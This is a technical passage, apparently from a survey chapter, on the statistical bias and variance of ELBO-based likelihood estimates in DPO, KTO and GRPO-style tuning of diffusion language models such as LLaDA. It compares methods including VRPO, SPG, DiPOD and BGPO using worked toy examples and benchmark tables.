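To estimate one ELBO for an answer of L tokens, the training program draws a whole number k between 1 and L, masks exactly k tokens at random, and runs the denoiser once. The estimate is

(L/k) × Σ log p(yᵢ | prompt, visible tokens), summed over the masked positions i

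and the program averages several such draws. This has the same average as the formula with a random masking rate λ, but it fluctuates less, because masking each token independently leaves the number of masked tokens to chance.

The toy text AB shows how much the estimate can vary from one draw to the next. Half the time, the program masks both tokens, and the estimate is log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39. A quarter of the time, it masks only the B, which gives 2 × log 0.9 = −0.21. In the remaining quarter, it masks only the A, which gives 2 × log 0.1 = −4.61. The average is −1.897, which is the ELBO computed earlier. The estimate varies more for longer answers. If the program masks a single token in a 200-token answer, it multiplies that token's log-probability by 200, so the estimate is −21 for a token with probability 0.9 and −461 for one with probability 0.1.

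### How noise biases the loss

The estimated preference score ŝ is correct on average, since it only adds and subtracts four unbiased estimates. But the loss computed from it is biased, because log σ is nonlinear. Suppose the true score is 0 and the noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The correct value of log σ(s) is log 0.5 = −0.693. The noisy values are log σ(2) = −0.127 and log σ(−2) = −2.127, which average to −1.127. More training pairs would not correct this, because the loss for each new pair is biased in the same way.

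The noise also changes the weight σ(−s) that each pair gets in DPO's gradient. At a true score of 2, the weight should be 0.12. With the same noise, the score is 0 or 4 and the weight averages 0.26, so a pair that the model has already learned counts more than twice as much as it should.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated score limits both the error and the variance of the loss for a pair. With ℓ as the loss computed from exact ELBOs and ℓ̂ as the noisy version,

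average of |ℓ̂ − ℓ| ≤ √Var(ŝ)

Var(ℓ̂) ≤ 4 Var(ŝ)

Both bounds hold because the slope of log σ never exceeds 1, so the loss changes by no more than the score does. They are fairly loose. In the example above, Var(ŝ) is 4, so the first bound allows an average error of 2, whereas the actual average error is 1 and the bias is 0.43. Similar bounds hold for the gradient if the gradient of each mask-prediction term is bounded. All of these results concern the distance to a loss with exact ELBOs, not the distance to a loss with exact likelihoods.

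### Reducing the noise

The variance of the score splits into the variances of the four estimates and a term for how they move together:

Var(ŝ) = β² × Σ [Var B̂_θ(y) + Var B̂_ref(y) − 2 Cov(B̂_θ(y), B̂_ref(y))], summed over y = y_w and y = y_l

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two estimates tend to be too high or too low at the same time.

The most direct remedy is to draw more masks for each ELBO. VRPO uses eight by default, so preference tuning takes about eight times as much compute as it would with one.

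The variance of an ELBO estimate also depends on how the program distributes a fixed number of mask draws across masking levels. It could pick a few levels and draw several masks at each, or pick a new level for every mask. With a levels and b masks per level, the variance is V₁/a + V₂/(ab), where V₁ comes from differences between levels and V₂ from differences between masks at the same level. For a fixed total ab, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when every mask has its own level.

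The remaining remedy is to give the trained model and the reference model the same masks for the same answer. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, though it is closer to common random numbers in statistics. The two models are identical at the start of training, so with shared masks their estimates for AB are equal. With separate masks, one estimate might be −0.21 and the other −4.61, a difference of 4.4 that comes only from the masks. Sharing masks takes no extra computation and adds no bias, and it reduces the variance of the difference as long as the two models' estimates remain positively correlated.

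Zhu and colleagues checked this on 128 examples and found a correlation of 0.99998 after 20 training steps and 0.999 in the finished model. Part of that correlation probably comes from differences between the examples, since a long answer has a low ELBO under both models regardless of which masks are used. The variances below are better evidence that sharing masks works.

### The LLaDA 1.5 experiment

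Zhu and colleagues started from LLaDA 8B Instruct, already fine-tuned by its developers on 4.5 million examples. They made one training pass over 350,000 preference pairs, in which they had replaced some of the preferred answers with output from stronger language models. About a third of the pairs were creative writing, 14% were mathematics and 5% were code. They set β to 0.2 and added an ordinary fine-tuning loss, weighted at 0.05, for stability. The run took about 405 GPU-hours, less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining.

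For comparison, they trained a "naive" version with one draw per ELBO and no shared masks. They also repeated the VRPO run with two other random seeds, which gives the intervals in the last column.

| Benchmark | Before tuning | Naive ELBO version of DPO | VRPO | 95% interval over three VRPO runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.4–84.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 42.2–43.8 |
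| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 33.1–38.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 50.3–53.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 40.4–44.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 62.8–67.4 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 | not measured |

VRPO scored higher than the naive version on every benchmark. Its improvement over the starting model is clear for GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. The intervals for GPQA and MBPP include the starting score, and the interval for MATH only just reaches it. The 350,000 pairs are not public, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on an open set of 10,000 mathematics pairs. On this smaller set, the naive version lowered the GSM8K score from 78.6 to 77.1, while VRPO raised it to 78.8, so the benefit of VRPO was mostly that it prevented a decline.

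They also varied the remedies one at a time:

| Masking levels × masks per level | Same masks for both models | Variance of score | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
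| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

In the last row, without shared masks, the variance of the score is about a thousand times larger, yet GSM8K falls by less than a point and Arena-Hard gives its best result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. The sigmoid may also partly explain the result. A variance of 2,184 gives the score a standard deviation of about 47, so σ(−ŝ) is almost always close to 0 or 1. Each pair then gets nearly full weight or almost none, largely by chance. This weights the training data poorly, but the weight can never exceed 1, so the variance of the gradient rises only about fourfold. The theorem for the loss involves only the variance of the score, which is evidently a poor guide to how much harm the noise does in practice.

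In *AR-MAP*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) independently tested VRPO on SDAR-8B, another diffusion language model. The model's average score across six benchmarks was 57.1 before tuning, 66.7 with plain ELBO-based DPO and 70.3 with VRPO. Other developers have adopted parts of the method. *DIFFA-2* (2026) applies it to a model that answers questions about audio, using four draws and shared masks. Bie and colleagues tuned the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 on 1.5 million pairs with an ELBO version of DPO, but took one draw per ELBO instead of several.

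### What the gap does to the preference score

Now suppose that the program could compute every ELBO exactly. Let G_θ(y) = log π_θ(y | x) − B_θ(y) be the gap for answer y under the trained model, and G_ref(y) the gap under the reference model. Substituting for each ELBO gives

s = β [log π_θ(y_w | x) − G_θ(y_w) − log π_ref(y_w | x) + G_ref(y_w)] − β [the same for y_l]

The log-likelihoods together make up the score that exact DPO would use. With ΔG(y) = G_θ(y) − G_ref(y), the change in the gap since training began, the rest becomes

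s = s_exact − β [ΔG(y_w) − ΔG(y_l)]

So even a gap of 29 doesn't affect the score if it is the same under both models. The score is distorted only if the gap changes between the models by different amounts for the two answers.

The toy text AB shows how the gap can change while the likelihood stays the same. The denoiser gave B a probability of 0.9 next to a visible A, and gave A a probability of 0.1 next to a visible B. Suppose that training moves these to 0.99 and 0.01 and leaves the first predictions at 0.5:

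| | Left-first order | Right-first order | Likelihood | ELBO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.897 | 0.511 |
| After | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.25 | −3.001 | 1.614 |

A sampler that fills positions in random order produces AB exactly as often as before, but the ELBO has fallen by 1.10. If AB is the rejected answer and β is 0.2, this drop raises the preference score by 0.22 without any real improvement. A sampler that always starts on the left now produces AB slightly more often.

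Training tends to move in this direction because of the logarithms inside the ELBO. For AB, the likelihood depends on the sum of the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, so lowering either by the same small amount has the same effect. The ELBO depends on the sum of their logarithms, so it falls nine times as fast when the 0.1 shrinks as when the 0.9 does. *SPG* (2025) works through a similar example and finds that the smaller probability dominates the ELBO's gradient. Lowering the ELBO of a rejected answer therefore mostly reduces the answer's probability under the orders that were already unlikely to produce it.

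For a preferred answer the same effect is more useful, since raising the smaller probability brings the two orders' probabilities closer together and usually narrows the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. But a higher ELBO does not guarantee a higher likelihood. If the 0.9 drops to 0.6 while the 0.1 rises to 0.2, the ELBO of AB improves from −1.897 to −1.753, but its likelihood falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The likelihood is certain to have risen only once the new ELBO exceeds the old log-likelihood, and a fall in the ELBO of any size does not guarantee that the likelihood has fallen.

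These two tendencies add up in the preference score s. If the gap narrows for preferred answers and widens for rejected ones, ΔG(y_w) is negative and ΔG(y_l) is positive, and both raise s above its exact value. The weight σ(−s) then shrinks, which makes the training updates smaller before the model has learned the preference.

### Is the gap negligible?

In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues argued that the ELBO's bias is negligible for a well-trained model when the diffusion steps are infinitely small, and that the symmetry of DPO's loss helps cancel the remaining bias. In the conference version, they are more careful in one place, writing only that the gap "can be small", but elsewhere they still call the bias negligible.

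The argument about step size is inconclusive for text. Smaller steps remove the error from filling several positions at once, but the orders can disagree just as much when the sampler fills one position at a time, as they do for AB. Suppose the gap starts at the 0.15 per token that Ivanov and colleagues measured. If it then grew by 10% for a 200-token rejected answer and stayed the same for the preferred one, the preference score would be too high by about 0.6 at β = 0.2.

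A test by Turok and colleagues of how well LLaDA-8B ranks answers to the same question gives another reason for doubt. They gave the model multiple-choice questions and took the highest-scoring candidate as its answer. With the ELBO as the score, the model averaged 54.3% over six benchmarks. With exact likelihoods, it averaged 56.8% when filling the most confident position first and 58.5% when filling from left to right. On one reading-comprehension test, the difference was almost ten points. Part of the difference comes from the change of order, so the test can't isolate the effect of the bound's looseness. It also leaves out DPO's subtraction of the reference model's ELBOs. But it suggests that errors in the ELBO differ between answers to the same prompt, in which case symmetry alone will not cancel them.

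*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the ELBO has proved tight and effective in practice, and cites VRPO as part of the evidence. VRPO's benchmark scores show that the ELBO is effective but not that it is tight, because a model can improve on benchmarks even if its preference scores are somewhat inflated.

The better defence of VRPO is that training changed the model only slightly. The learning rate was low, the model saw each pair once, and the added fine-tuning loss kept raising an ELBO directly, so ΔG may well have stayed small. But Zhu and colleagues did not measure ΔG, and their theorems do not cover it. The problem is more pressing in reinforcement learning, where *GDSD* (2026) finds that the ELBO's bias can contribute to training collapse.

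### Results depend on the sampler

The ELBO assumes that positions are filled in random order, so it is not necessarily a lower bound for the samplers most people use. For example, the ELBO of AB corresponds to a probability of 0.15, but a sampler that always starts on the right produces AB with probability 0.05.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model with three samplers, both before and after tuning. The first follows the original random process. The second applies that process within blocks, which it generates from left to right. The third keeps the tokens the denoiser is most confident about and masks the others again.

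| Sampler | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.2 → 55.7 | 12.2 → 17.1 | 55.2 → 59.4 |
| Blocks from left to right | 78.6 → 83.3 | 47.6 → 52.4 | 61.7 → 66.2 |
| Most confident first | 69.4 → 70.3 | 49.4 → 47.0 | 62.2 → 60.1 |

Tuning raised scores on all three benchmarks with the first two samplers, but lowered them on two benchmarks with the confidence-based sampler. The main results do not show this because they use the best sampler for each benchmark, both before and after tuning. Someone who kept using LLaDA with the confidence-based sampler would have a model that programs slightly worse after tuning than before.

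### ELBO-KTO: one answer at a time

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, made the same substitution in KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Their method, ELBO-KTO, computes a margin for each answer,

m(y) = B_θ(y) − B_ref(y)

and minimises 1 − σ(β(m − b)) for a good answer and 1 − σ(β(b − m)) for a bad one. It takes over VRPO's shared masks and spreads its draws over different masking levels. Since it scores one answer at a time, each example needs half as many passes through the network as a DPO pair.

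The method differs from KTO in its baseline b. Estimating KTO's reference point, a KL divergence, would require many extra ELBOs for a diffusion model, so Jindal and colleagues use the average margin of the batch, which they already have. They prove that no other baseline shared by the whole batch gives less noise in the differences m − b. In three comparisons with different settings, adding the baseline raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points. But the average margin is not a KL divergence and can be negative, so KTO's original reason for the reference point no longer applies.

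Jindal and colleagues also show that noise biases the loss, on average, by at most β/4 times the typical noise in m − b, multiplied by the larger of the two weights for good and bad answers. With β = 0.1, weights of 1 and typical noise of 10, the bound is 0.25, while the loss itself lies between 0 and 1. Like the bound for VRPO, this bound is relative to the loss computed with exact ELBOs, so it does not cover the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood.

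The gap is harder to remove here than in DPO. The margin equals the true log-ratio minus ΔG(y), the change in the gap, and subtracting the batch average removes only the average change. If the gap narrows for good answers and widens for bad ones, errors remain in the margins for both.

The experiments used LLaDA 8B Instruct and two public datasets. GPT-4o-mini compared each tuned model's answers with the original model's, with each pair presented in both orders. Ties counted as half a win.

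| Answers compared with the original model's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| The dataset's own good answers | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| The dataset's own bad answers | 47.3% | 40.0% |

A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave ELBO-KTO 63.8% and 62.2%, so the result does not depend on one judge. The comparison with LLaDA 1.5 is less informative, as Jindal and colleagues acknowledge. They trained ELBO-KTO on the same kind of data as the test prompts, whereas LLaDA 1.5 was trained on a different and much larger collection. We therefore cannot tell from these figures whether KTO or DPO works better with a lower bound. On other benchmarks the tuned model was about as good as the original or better. Its GSM8K score rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 78.0% to 77.3%.

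Removing good examples from the training set hurt much more than removing bad ones. This could be because the model learns less from lowering a lower bound than from raising it. But Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with autoregressive models, which have exact likelihoods, so the bound may not be the cause.

### What remains of DPO's guarantee

With exact likelihoods, enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, DPO arrives at the best possible model for the reward and the KL penalty, π* ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). The same reasoning works for the ELBO version up to a point. If the data cover all pairs of answers, the loss is lowest when the preference score equals the difference in reward for every pair. This requires

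B_θ(y) − B_ref(y) = r(x, y)/β + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. Replacing each ELBO with the log-likelihood minus the gap gives

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( [r(x, y) + β ΔG(y)] / β )

The tuned model is therefore optimal for a slightly different reward, r + β ΔG. An answer whose gap has grown receives a bonus that did not come from the raters, which is 0.22 in the AB example. If ΔG is the same for all answers to a prompt, the bonus has no effect and DPO's original guarantee holds in full, but only for a sampler that fills positions in random order. The true KL divergence from the reference model is also uncertain because it equals the average of B_θ − B_ref over the model's own answers plus the average of ΔG, and the program can estimate only the first term.

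Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, which weakens the guarantee even for autoregressive models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which many different models minimise the exact DPO loss. Raters have compared only two of three possible answers, so a model can reach the minimum by never writing the rejected one, however it divides the remaining probability between the preferred answer and the unrated one.

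ELBOs can also all fall together, unlike exact likelihoods, which must sum to 1. If the denoiser's probabilities for each answer came to vary more across unmasking orders, and this lowered every ELBO by the same amount, the preference score would not change. VRPO's added fine-tuning loss discourages this because it rises whenever the ELBOs of the answers it covers fall.

Developers have made many diffusion language models, including SDAR, by further training an autoregressive model, so the two have the same architecture. Lin and colleagues use this to avoid training on the ELBO. They run ordinary DPO on the original autoregressive model, which has exact likelihoods, then multiply the resulting change in weights by a factor and add it to the diffusion model's weights. They choose the factor by checking how often the combined model ranks training pairs correctly, and only this step needs an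 estimate based on random masks. On SDAR-8B the method averaged 72.2, against 70.3 for VRPO. It is sensitive to the factor, and raising it from 2 to 3 cut SDAR's GSM8K score from 90.8 to 60.4. DPO's guarantee applies to the autoregressive model, and no theorem extends it to the diffusion model.

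## Reinforcement learning with likelihood bounds

Preference tuning trains on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new ones throughout training, so an error in one update changes the answers used in later updates. Reinforcement learning also needs many more likelihood estimates, since GRPO scores every answer in every group under the current model, the old one and often the reference model. The first such method for diffusion language models therefore used an estimate that takes very little compute.

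### One pass with the answer masked

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, introduced diffu-GRPO, which replaces every token probability in GRPO with the denoiser's prediction when the whole answer is masked:

log π(y | x) ≈ Σ log p(yᵢ | x′, every answer token masked), summed over all positions i

Here x′ is the prompt with some of its tokens masked at random. A single pass of the denoiser gives every term. LLaDA's own likelihood estimate averages over 128 random masks, which would take far too much memory during reinforcement learning. Each update draws a new x′, so several updates on the same batch use slightly different versions of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that this variation works as a regulariser, which let them make more updates per batch and spend less time sampling.

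If the prompt were left intact, the estimate would be exact for a sampler that filled every position in a single step, but nobody samples that way because the text would be very poor. Suppose a model should answer "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. With both positions masked, it gives "New" and "York" a probability of 0.5 each, so the estimate for "New York" is 0.25 instead of 0.5. "New Angeles" also gets 0.25, although a model that fills one blank at a time would never write it. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) states that such approximations "do not capture correlations among different positions in the response". For a worked solution, the estimate scores the final number without conditioning on any of the working.

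This also limits what the model can learn directly. No term in the estimate contains the probability of "York" next to a visible "New", so training can improve that prediction only through the weights it shares with other predictions. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) uses the one-pass estimate for both the importance ratios and the KL penalty despite its bias, because it is faster.

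Even so, with answers of 256 tokens, diffu-GRPO raised LLaDA 8B Instruct's score from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 6.7% to 12.9% on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. On Countdown, a game in which the model must reach a target number by combining three given numbers, the score rose from 19.5% to 31.3%. These scores are slightly optimistic because Zhao and colleagues report the best of several checkpoints.

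### The ELBO in a policy gradient

The ELBO averages over all levels of masking, so it includes the predictions for partly filled answers that the one-pass estimate leaves out. With B_θ(y) as the ELBO of answer y and A as its advantage, the policy gradient becomes

update = average of A(x, y) × ∇B_θ(y), over answers y drawn from the model

Raising a good answer's ELBO far enough forces its likelihood up, but, as in preference tuning, lowering a bad answer's ELBO by any amount does not guarantee that the answer becomes less likely. If training lowers a bad answer's ELBO from −12 to −20, its log-likelihood may stay at −10 while the gap between the two widens from 2 to 10.

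Leaving out the bad answers would avoid the problem but discard half of the training signal, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which makes the positive and negative advantages in each group add up to zero. When *SPG* dropped answers with negative advantages, the average score on Countdown fell from 67.1 to 45.5. Lowering a lower bound on bad answers was unsound in theory, but it worked much better in that experiment than ignoring them.

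### An upper bound for bad answers

Sandwiched policy gradient (SPG) raises the ELBO of good answers and lowers an upper bound on the log-likelihood of bad ones. If the upper bound falls below a bad answer's old log-likelihood, the log-likelihood must have fallen too.

The part of the upper bound that training uses is

U_θ(y) = Σ (1/γ) log mᵢ, summed over all positions i

where mᵢ is the average over λ and random masks of (1/λ) × p(yᵢ | visible tokens)^γ, counted as zero whenever yᵢ is visible. The exponent γ is at least 1. The ELBO averages the logarithms of the predictions, whereas U takes the logarithm of an average, so U is never below the ELBO.

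But U is an upper bound only after a constant is added. *SPG* proves that log π_θ(y | x) ≤ U_θ(y) + C, where C does not depend on the network's parameters. C has zero gradient, so it does not affect training, but the guarantee still requires it. For an answer of L tokens and T evenly spaced noise levels, the paper's expression for C equals (L²/γ) × log(T − 1). With 200 tokens, 100 levels and γ = 1.5, that is more than 120,000, while the log-likelihood of such an answer might be a few hundred below zero. C also grows without bound as T increases, and SPG trains in the limit of infinitely many noise levels. In practice, then, no fall in U can prove that a bad answer has become less likely.

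The more convincing argument for U is that its gradient puts more of the update on confident predictions. The smallest probabilities dominate the ELBO's gradient, as they do for the toy text AB, whereas U gives each prediction's log-probability a weight proportional to p^γ. With γ = 1.5, U is almost equally sensitive to AB's predictions of 0.1 and 0.9, as the true likelihood is.

U is harder to estimate than the ELBO. It takes the logarithm of an average over masks, so an estimate from a few masks is too low on average. It also gives almost no gradient to predictions with very small probabilities. SPG therefore uses an equal mixture of U and the ELBO for bad answers, which keeps some weight on every prediction. *SPG* proves that the best mixture has a less noisy gradient than either bound alone. But the best proportion differs between parameters, and the theorem does not cover the fixed,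 equal mixture used in the experiments.

### Masks that resemble the sampler's states

SPG also changes which masks it uses. LLaDA's usual sampler splits the answer into blocks of 32 tokens and finishes each block before starting the next. While it works on the third block, the first two are complete and all later blocks are fully masked. Random masking scatters masked tokens over the whole answer, so it mostly produces states that this sampler never reaches.

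Block-wise masking picks one block at random, leaves the earlier blocks visible, masks all the later ones and masks random tokens within the chosen block. Like diffu-GRPO, it also masks a small share of the prompt, here 15%, and it does the same to the earlier blocks. Apart from this extra masking, the resulting quantity corresponds to a likelihood lower bound for a sampler that fills the blocks in sequence and the tokens within each block in random order.

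The main experiments started from LLaDA 8B Instruct. The scores below are for answers of 256 tokens. UniGRPO is an earlier method that uses an ELBO with random masks in GRPO. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH. The Sudoku prompts included three solved examples.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| diffu-GRPO | 80.6 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
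| UniGRPO | 82.5 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| SPG, upper bound only | 83.8 | 37.6 | 71.5 | 87.1 |
| SPG, mixture | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The ablations, which average over answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, show how much of this came from the upper bound:

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
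| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Replacing the ELBO with the mixture raised scores by 1.0 to 7.6 points. On Countdown, the masks made a larger difference. Switching from block-wise to random masks lowered the mixture's score from 69.9 to 62.8, and the score of the upper bound alone from 69.3 to 45.4. UniGRPO averaged 48.2 on Countdown over the three lengths. SPG improved on that by 22 points, but the version that used the ELBO for every answer already improved on it by about 19. That version differed from UniGRPO in its masks and had no importance ratios.

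### How training widens the gap

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, look at the gradient of the ELBO instead of its value. With G_θ(y) as the gap,

∇B_θ(y) = ∇log π_θ(y | x) − ∇G_θ(y)

Only the first term belongs in a policy gradient. For a bad answer, the advantage is negative, so the second term widens the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, which tends to make later updates less accurate. Jiang and colleagues call this "double drift," in which the ELBO moves away from the log-likelihood and the update direction then moves away from the true policy gradient.

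They also explain why such training often starts well. The gap is never negative, so wherever it is zero it is at its minimum, and its gradient is zero too. If the gap is a smooth function of the parameters, the error in the average update is at most

A_max × √(2 × K × average gap)

where A_max is the largest advantage and K measures how quickly the gap's gradient can change. A model with no gap would therefore begin with exact updates. Real models do not begin there, as the gap of about 0.15 per token that Ivanov and colleagues measured shows.

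To observe the drift directly, Jiang and colleagues trained a model of two-token texts made of the letters A and B. Its six parameters set the probability of an A in each position when the other position is masked, holds an A or holds a B. All six started at the same value, so the two filling orders initially agreed and the gap was zero. The rewards were 0.8 for AA, 1 for AB, 0.7 for BA and 1 for BB. The model was small enough to compute the ELBO, the likelihood and the average update exactly, without sampling noise.

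Over 1,500 updates, the gap for AA, whose reward was below average, grew substantially with the plain ELBO method. It grew less with SPG but did not stay near zero. The plot in an earlier anonymous version, *Diffusion Policy Optimization without Drifting Apart*, shows the gap staying below 0.2, which is small, but the text was only two tokens long.

### Closing the gap with the model's own answers

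The remedy in DiPOD is to train the model on its own answers. If y comes from the current model π_old, then

average of B_θ(y) = constant − KL(π_old ‖ π_θ) − average of G_θ(y)

Neither the KL divergence nor the gap can be negative, so the ELBO is highest when both are zero. At that point the model gives every answer the same probability as before. Jiang and colleagues call this step self-distillation and alternate it with policy gradient updates. They prove that if every self-distillation step comes within ε of the best possible ELBO and leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, a small enough policy gradient update improves the expected reward unless the true gradient is already on the order of √ε.

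The proof assumes that the network can represent its current distribution with no gap. That would require its predictions to agree under every filling order, which *PIG* argues is impossible for a network of finite capacity.

Running self-distillation to the end before every update would be slow, so the practical version adds a small multiple of the ELBO's gradient to each update:

update = average of A(x, y) × ∇B_θ(y) + w × ∇B_θ(y)

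This is the same as adding w to every advantage. With exact likelihoods and answers from the current model, this shift would have no effect on average, because the average of ∇log π_θ over the model's own answers is zero. With the ELBO, the shift contributes −w × ∇G_θ on average, which narrows the gap. The choice of baseline therefore affects the direction of the update here, whereas in an ordinary policy gradient it affects only the noise.

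The same addition works with SPG, but the theory fits less well because SPG's training quantity U can have the wrong gradient even when the gap is zero. If the model writes "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often and both filling orders agree, the true gradient gives equal weight to predicting "New" with the other position masked and predicting it with "York" visible. With γ = 1, U gives the second prediction twice the weight of the first.

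### DiPOD's results

Jiang and colleagues tested the practical version on LLaDA 8B Instruct with w = 0.05 and answers of 256 tokens. Their plain ELBO method adapts flow policy optimization, which comes from robot control, to the GRPO setting. Adding DiPOD to it raised Countdown from 12.5 to 75.4, Sudoku from 6.9 to 25.8 and GSM8K from 81.5 to 83.2. Added to SPG, it raised GSM8K from 84.2 to 84.9 and MATH500 from 37.8 to 40.0. The largest gains over SPG, on Countdown and Sudoku, did not carry over to other answer lengths:

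| Answer length | Countdown, SPG | Countdown, SPG with DiPOD | Sudoku, SPG | Sudoku, SPG with DiPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 68.8 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| 256 tokens | 52.0 | 80.1 | 25.1 | 97.6 |
| 512 tokens | 70.3 | 55.5 | 40.6 | 36.4 |

SPG's Sudoku scores are far lower here than the 94.0 in the earlier table because the task is different. *SPG* put three solved puzzles in each prompt, in both training and testing, because without them the untrained model solved too few puzzles to learn from. It also divided the puzzles so that no solution appeared in both the training and the test set. Jiang and colleagues used prompts without examples. When they repeated the comparison with three examples, SPG reached nearly the highest possible score, and DiPOD's only advantage was reaching it faster.

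Without examples, Sudoku runs tend to end near 25%, 40% or 100%. Jiang and colleagues kept the random seed fixed and note that results can vary substantially with it. The jump from 25.1% to 97.6% may therefore come from comparing a lucky run with an unlucky one.

The Countdown result is sensitive to the weight w. At 256 tokens, the score was 55.5 with w = 0.03, 80.1 with 0.05, 71.1 with 0.06 and 52.7 with 0.07. Without the extra term, it was 52.0, so the benefit nearly disappears just outside a narrow range. These scores also come from single runs.

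The baseline also changed between versions of the paper. The earlier version used the scores that *SPG* had published, and DiPOD lowered SPG's GSM8K score from 86.1 to 82.9. DiPOD's gain over the plain ELBO method on Countdown, from 12.5 to 57.0, was also smaller than in the later version. The later version lists lower scores for SPG at 256 tokens, including 52.0 on Countdown, compared with the 70.7 that *SPG* reported. Against the published score, DiPOD's gain on Countdown is about 9 points instead of 28. The two-token experiment is good evidence that the gap grows, but the evidence that closing it improves large models is weaker.

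### Noise in the importance ratios

The formulas so far assume that each batch serves for one update. When developers reuse a batch, PPO and GRPO need importance ratios, and with an ELBO the ratio for an answer becomes

ρ̂ = exp(B̂_θ(y) − B̂_old(y))

where the hats mark estimates from a few random masks. Noise that averages to zero in the exponent does not average to zero in the ratio. Suppose that the model has not changed, so that the true ratio is 1, and that the noise in the exponent has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The average ratio is then e^0.5, or 1.65, and 84% of the estimates fall outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

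Clipping makes this worse for bad answers than for good ones, because PPO does not cap a bad answer's ratio from above. If a bad answer's ratio is 5 by chance, its gradient is multiplied by 5. If the noise is unrelated to the gradients, the average weight in this example is 0.34 for good answers and 1.47 for bad ones, when both should be 1. Bad answers therefore count more than four times as much as good ones, and lowering the ELBO is least reliable for bad answers.

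*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* addresses this asymmetry. It clips every ratio, whatever the sign of the advantage, and divides the update by the sum of the ratios instead of by the group's fixed size, so that a few huge ratios cannot produce a huge update.

Using the same masks for both models, as VRPO does, gives a ratio of exactly 1 before the first update, but the noise returns as the models diverge. Group diffusion policy optimization (GDPO) reduces the noise in the ELBO itself by evaluating it at a few fixed masking rates, chosen as in numerical integration, instead of at random ones.

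Drawing more masks would be the obvious solution, but memory limits it. The exponential depends on all the masks at once, so the program has to keep the intermediate results of every pass until it can compute the gradient. On GPUs of the H800 type, this left Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*, with room for four masks per answer, or two for programming problems. Their method, BGPO, replaces the exponential with a lower bound that is a plain sum over masks. With dⱼ as the difference between the two models' estimates for mask j, and n masks, it uses

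A × (1/n) × Σ (1 + dⱼ) for a good answer, and A × (1/n) × Σ exp(dⱼ) for a bad one

The program can process each mask separately and discard the intermediate results, so memory use no longer grows with n. Lin and colleagues used 16 masks for most tasks and 32 for Sudoku. If each batch is used for one update, every dⱼ is zero, and the value and gradient equal those of the original objective. BGPO then amounts to the plain ELBO policy gradient with more masks.

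| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Sudoku | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 39.6 | 79.3 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| diffu-GRPO | 43.1 | 82.1 | 47.0 | 40.3 | 26.7 | 53.1 |
| ELBO ratios, two or four masks | 44.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 84.8 |
| BGPO | 45.7 | 84.3 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 26.9 | 87.5 |

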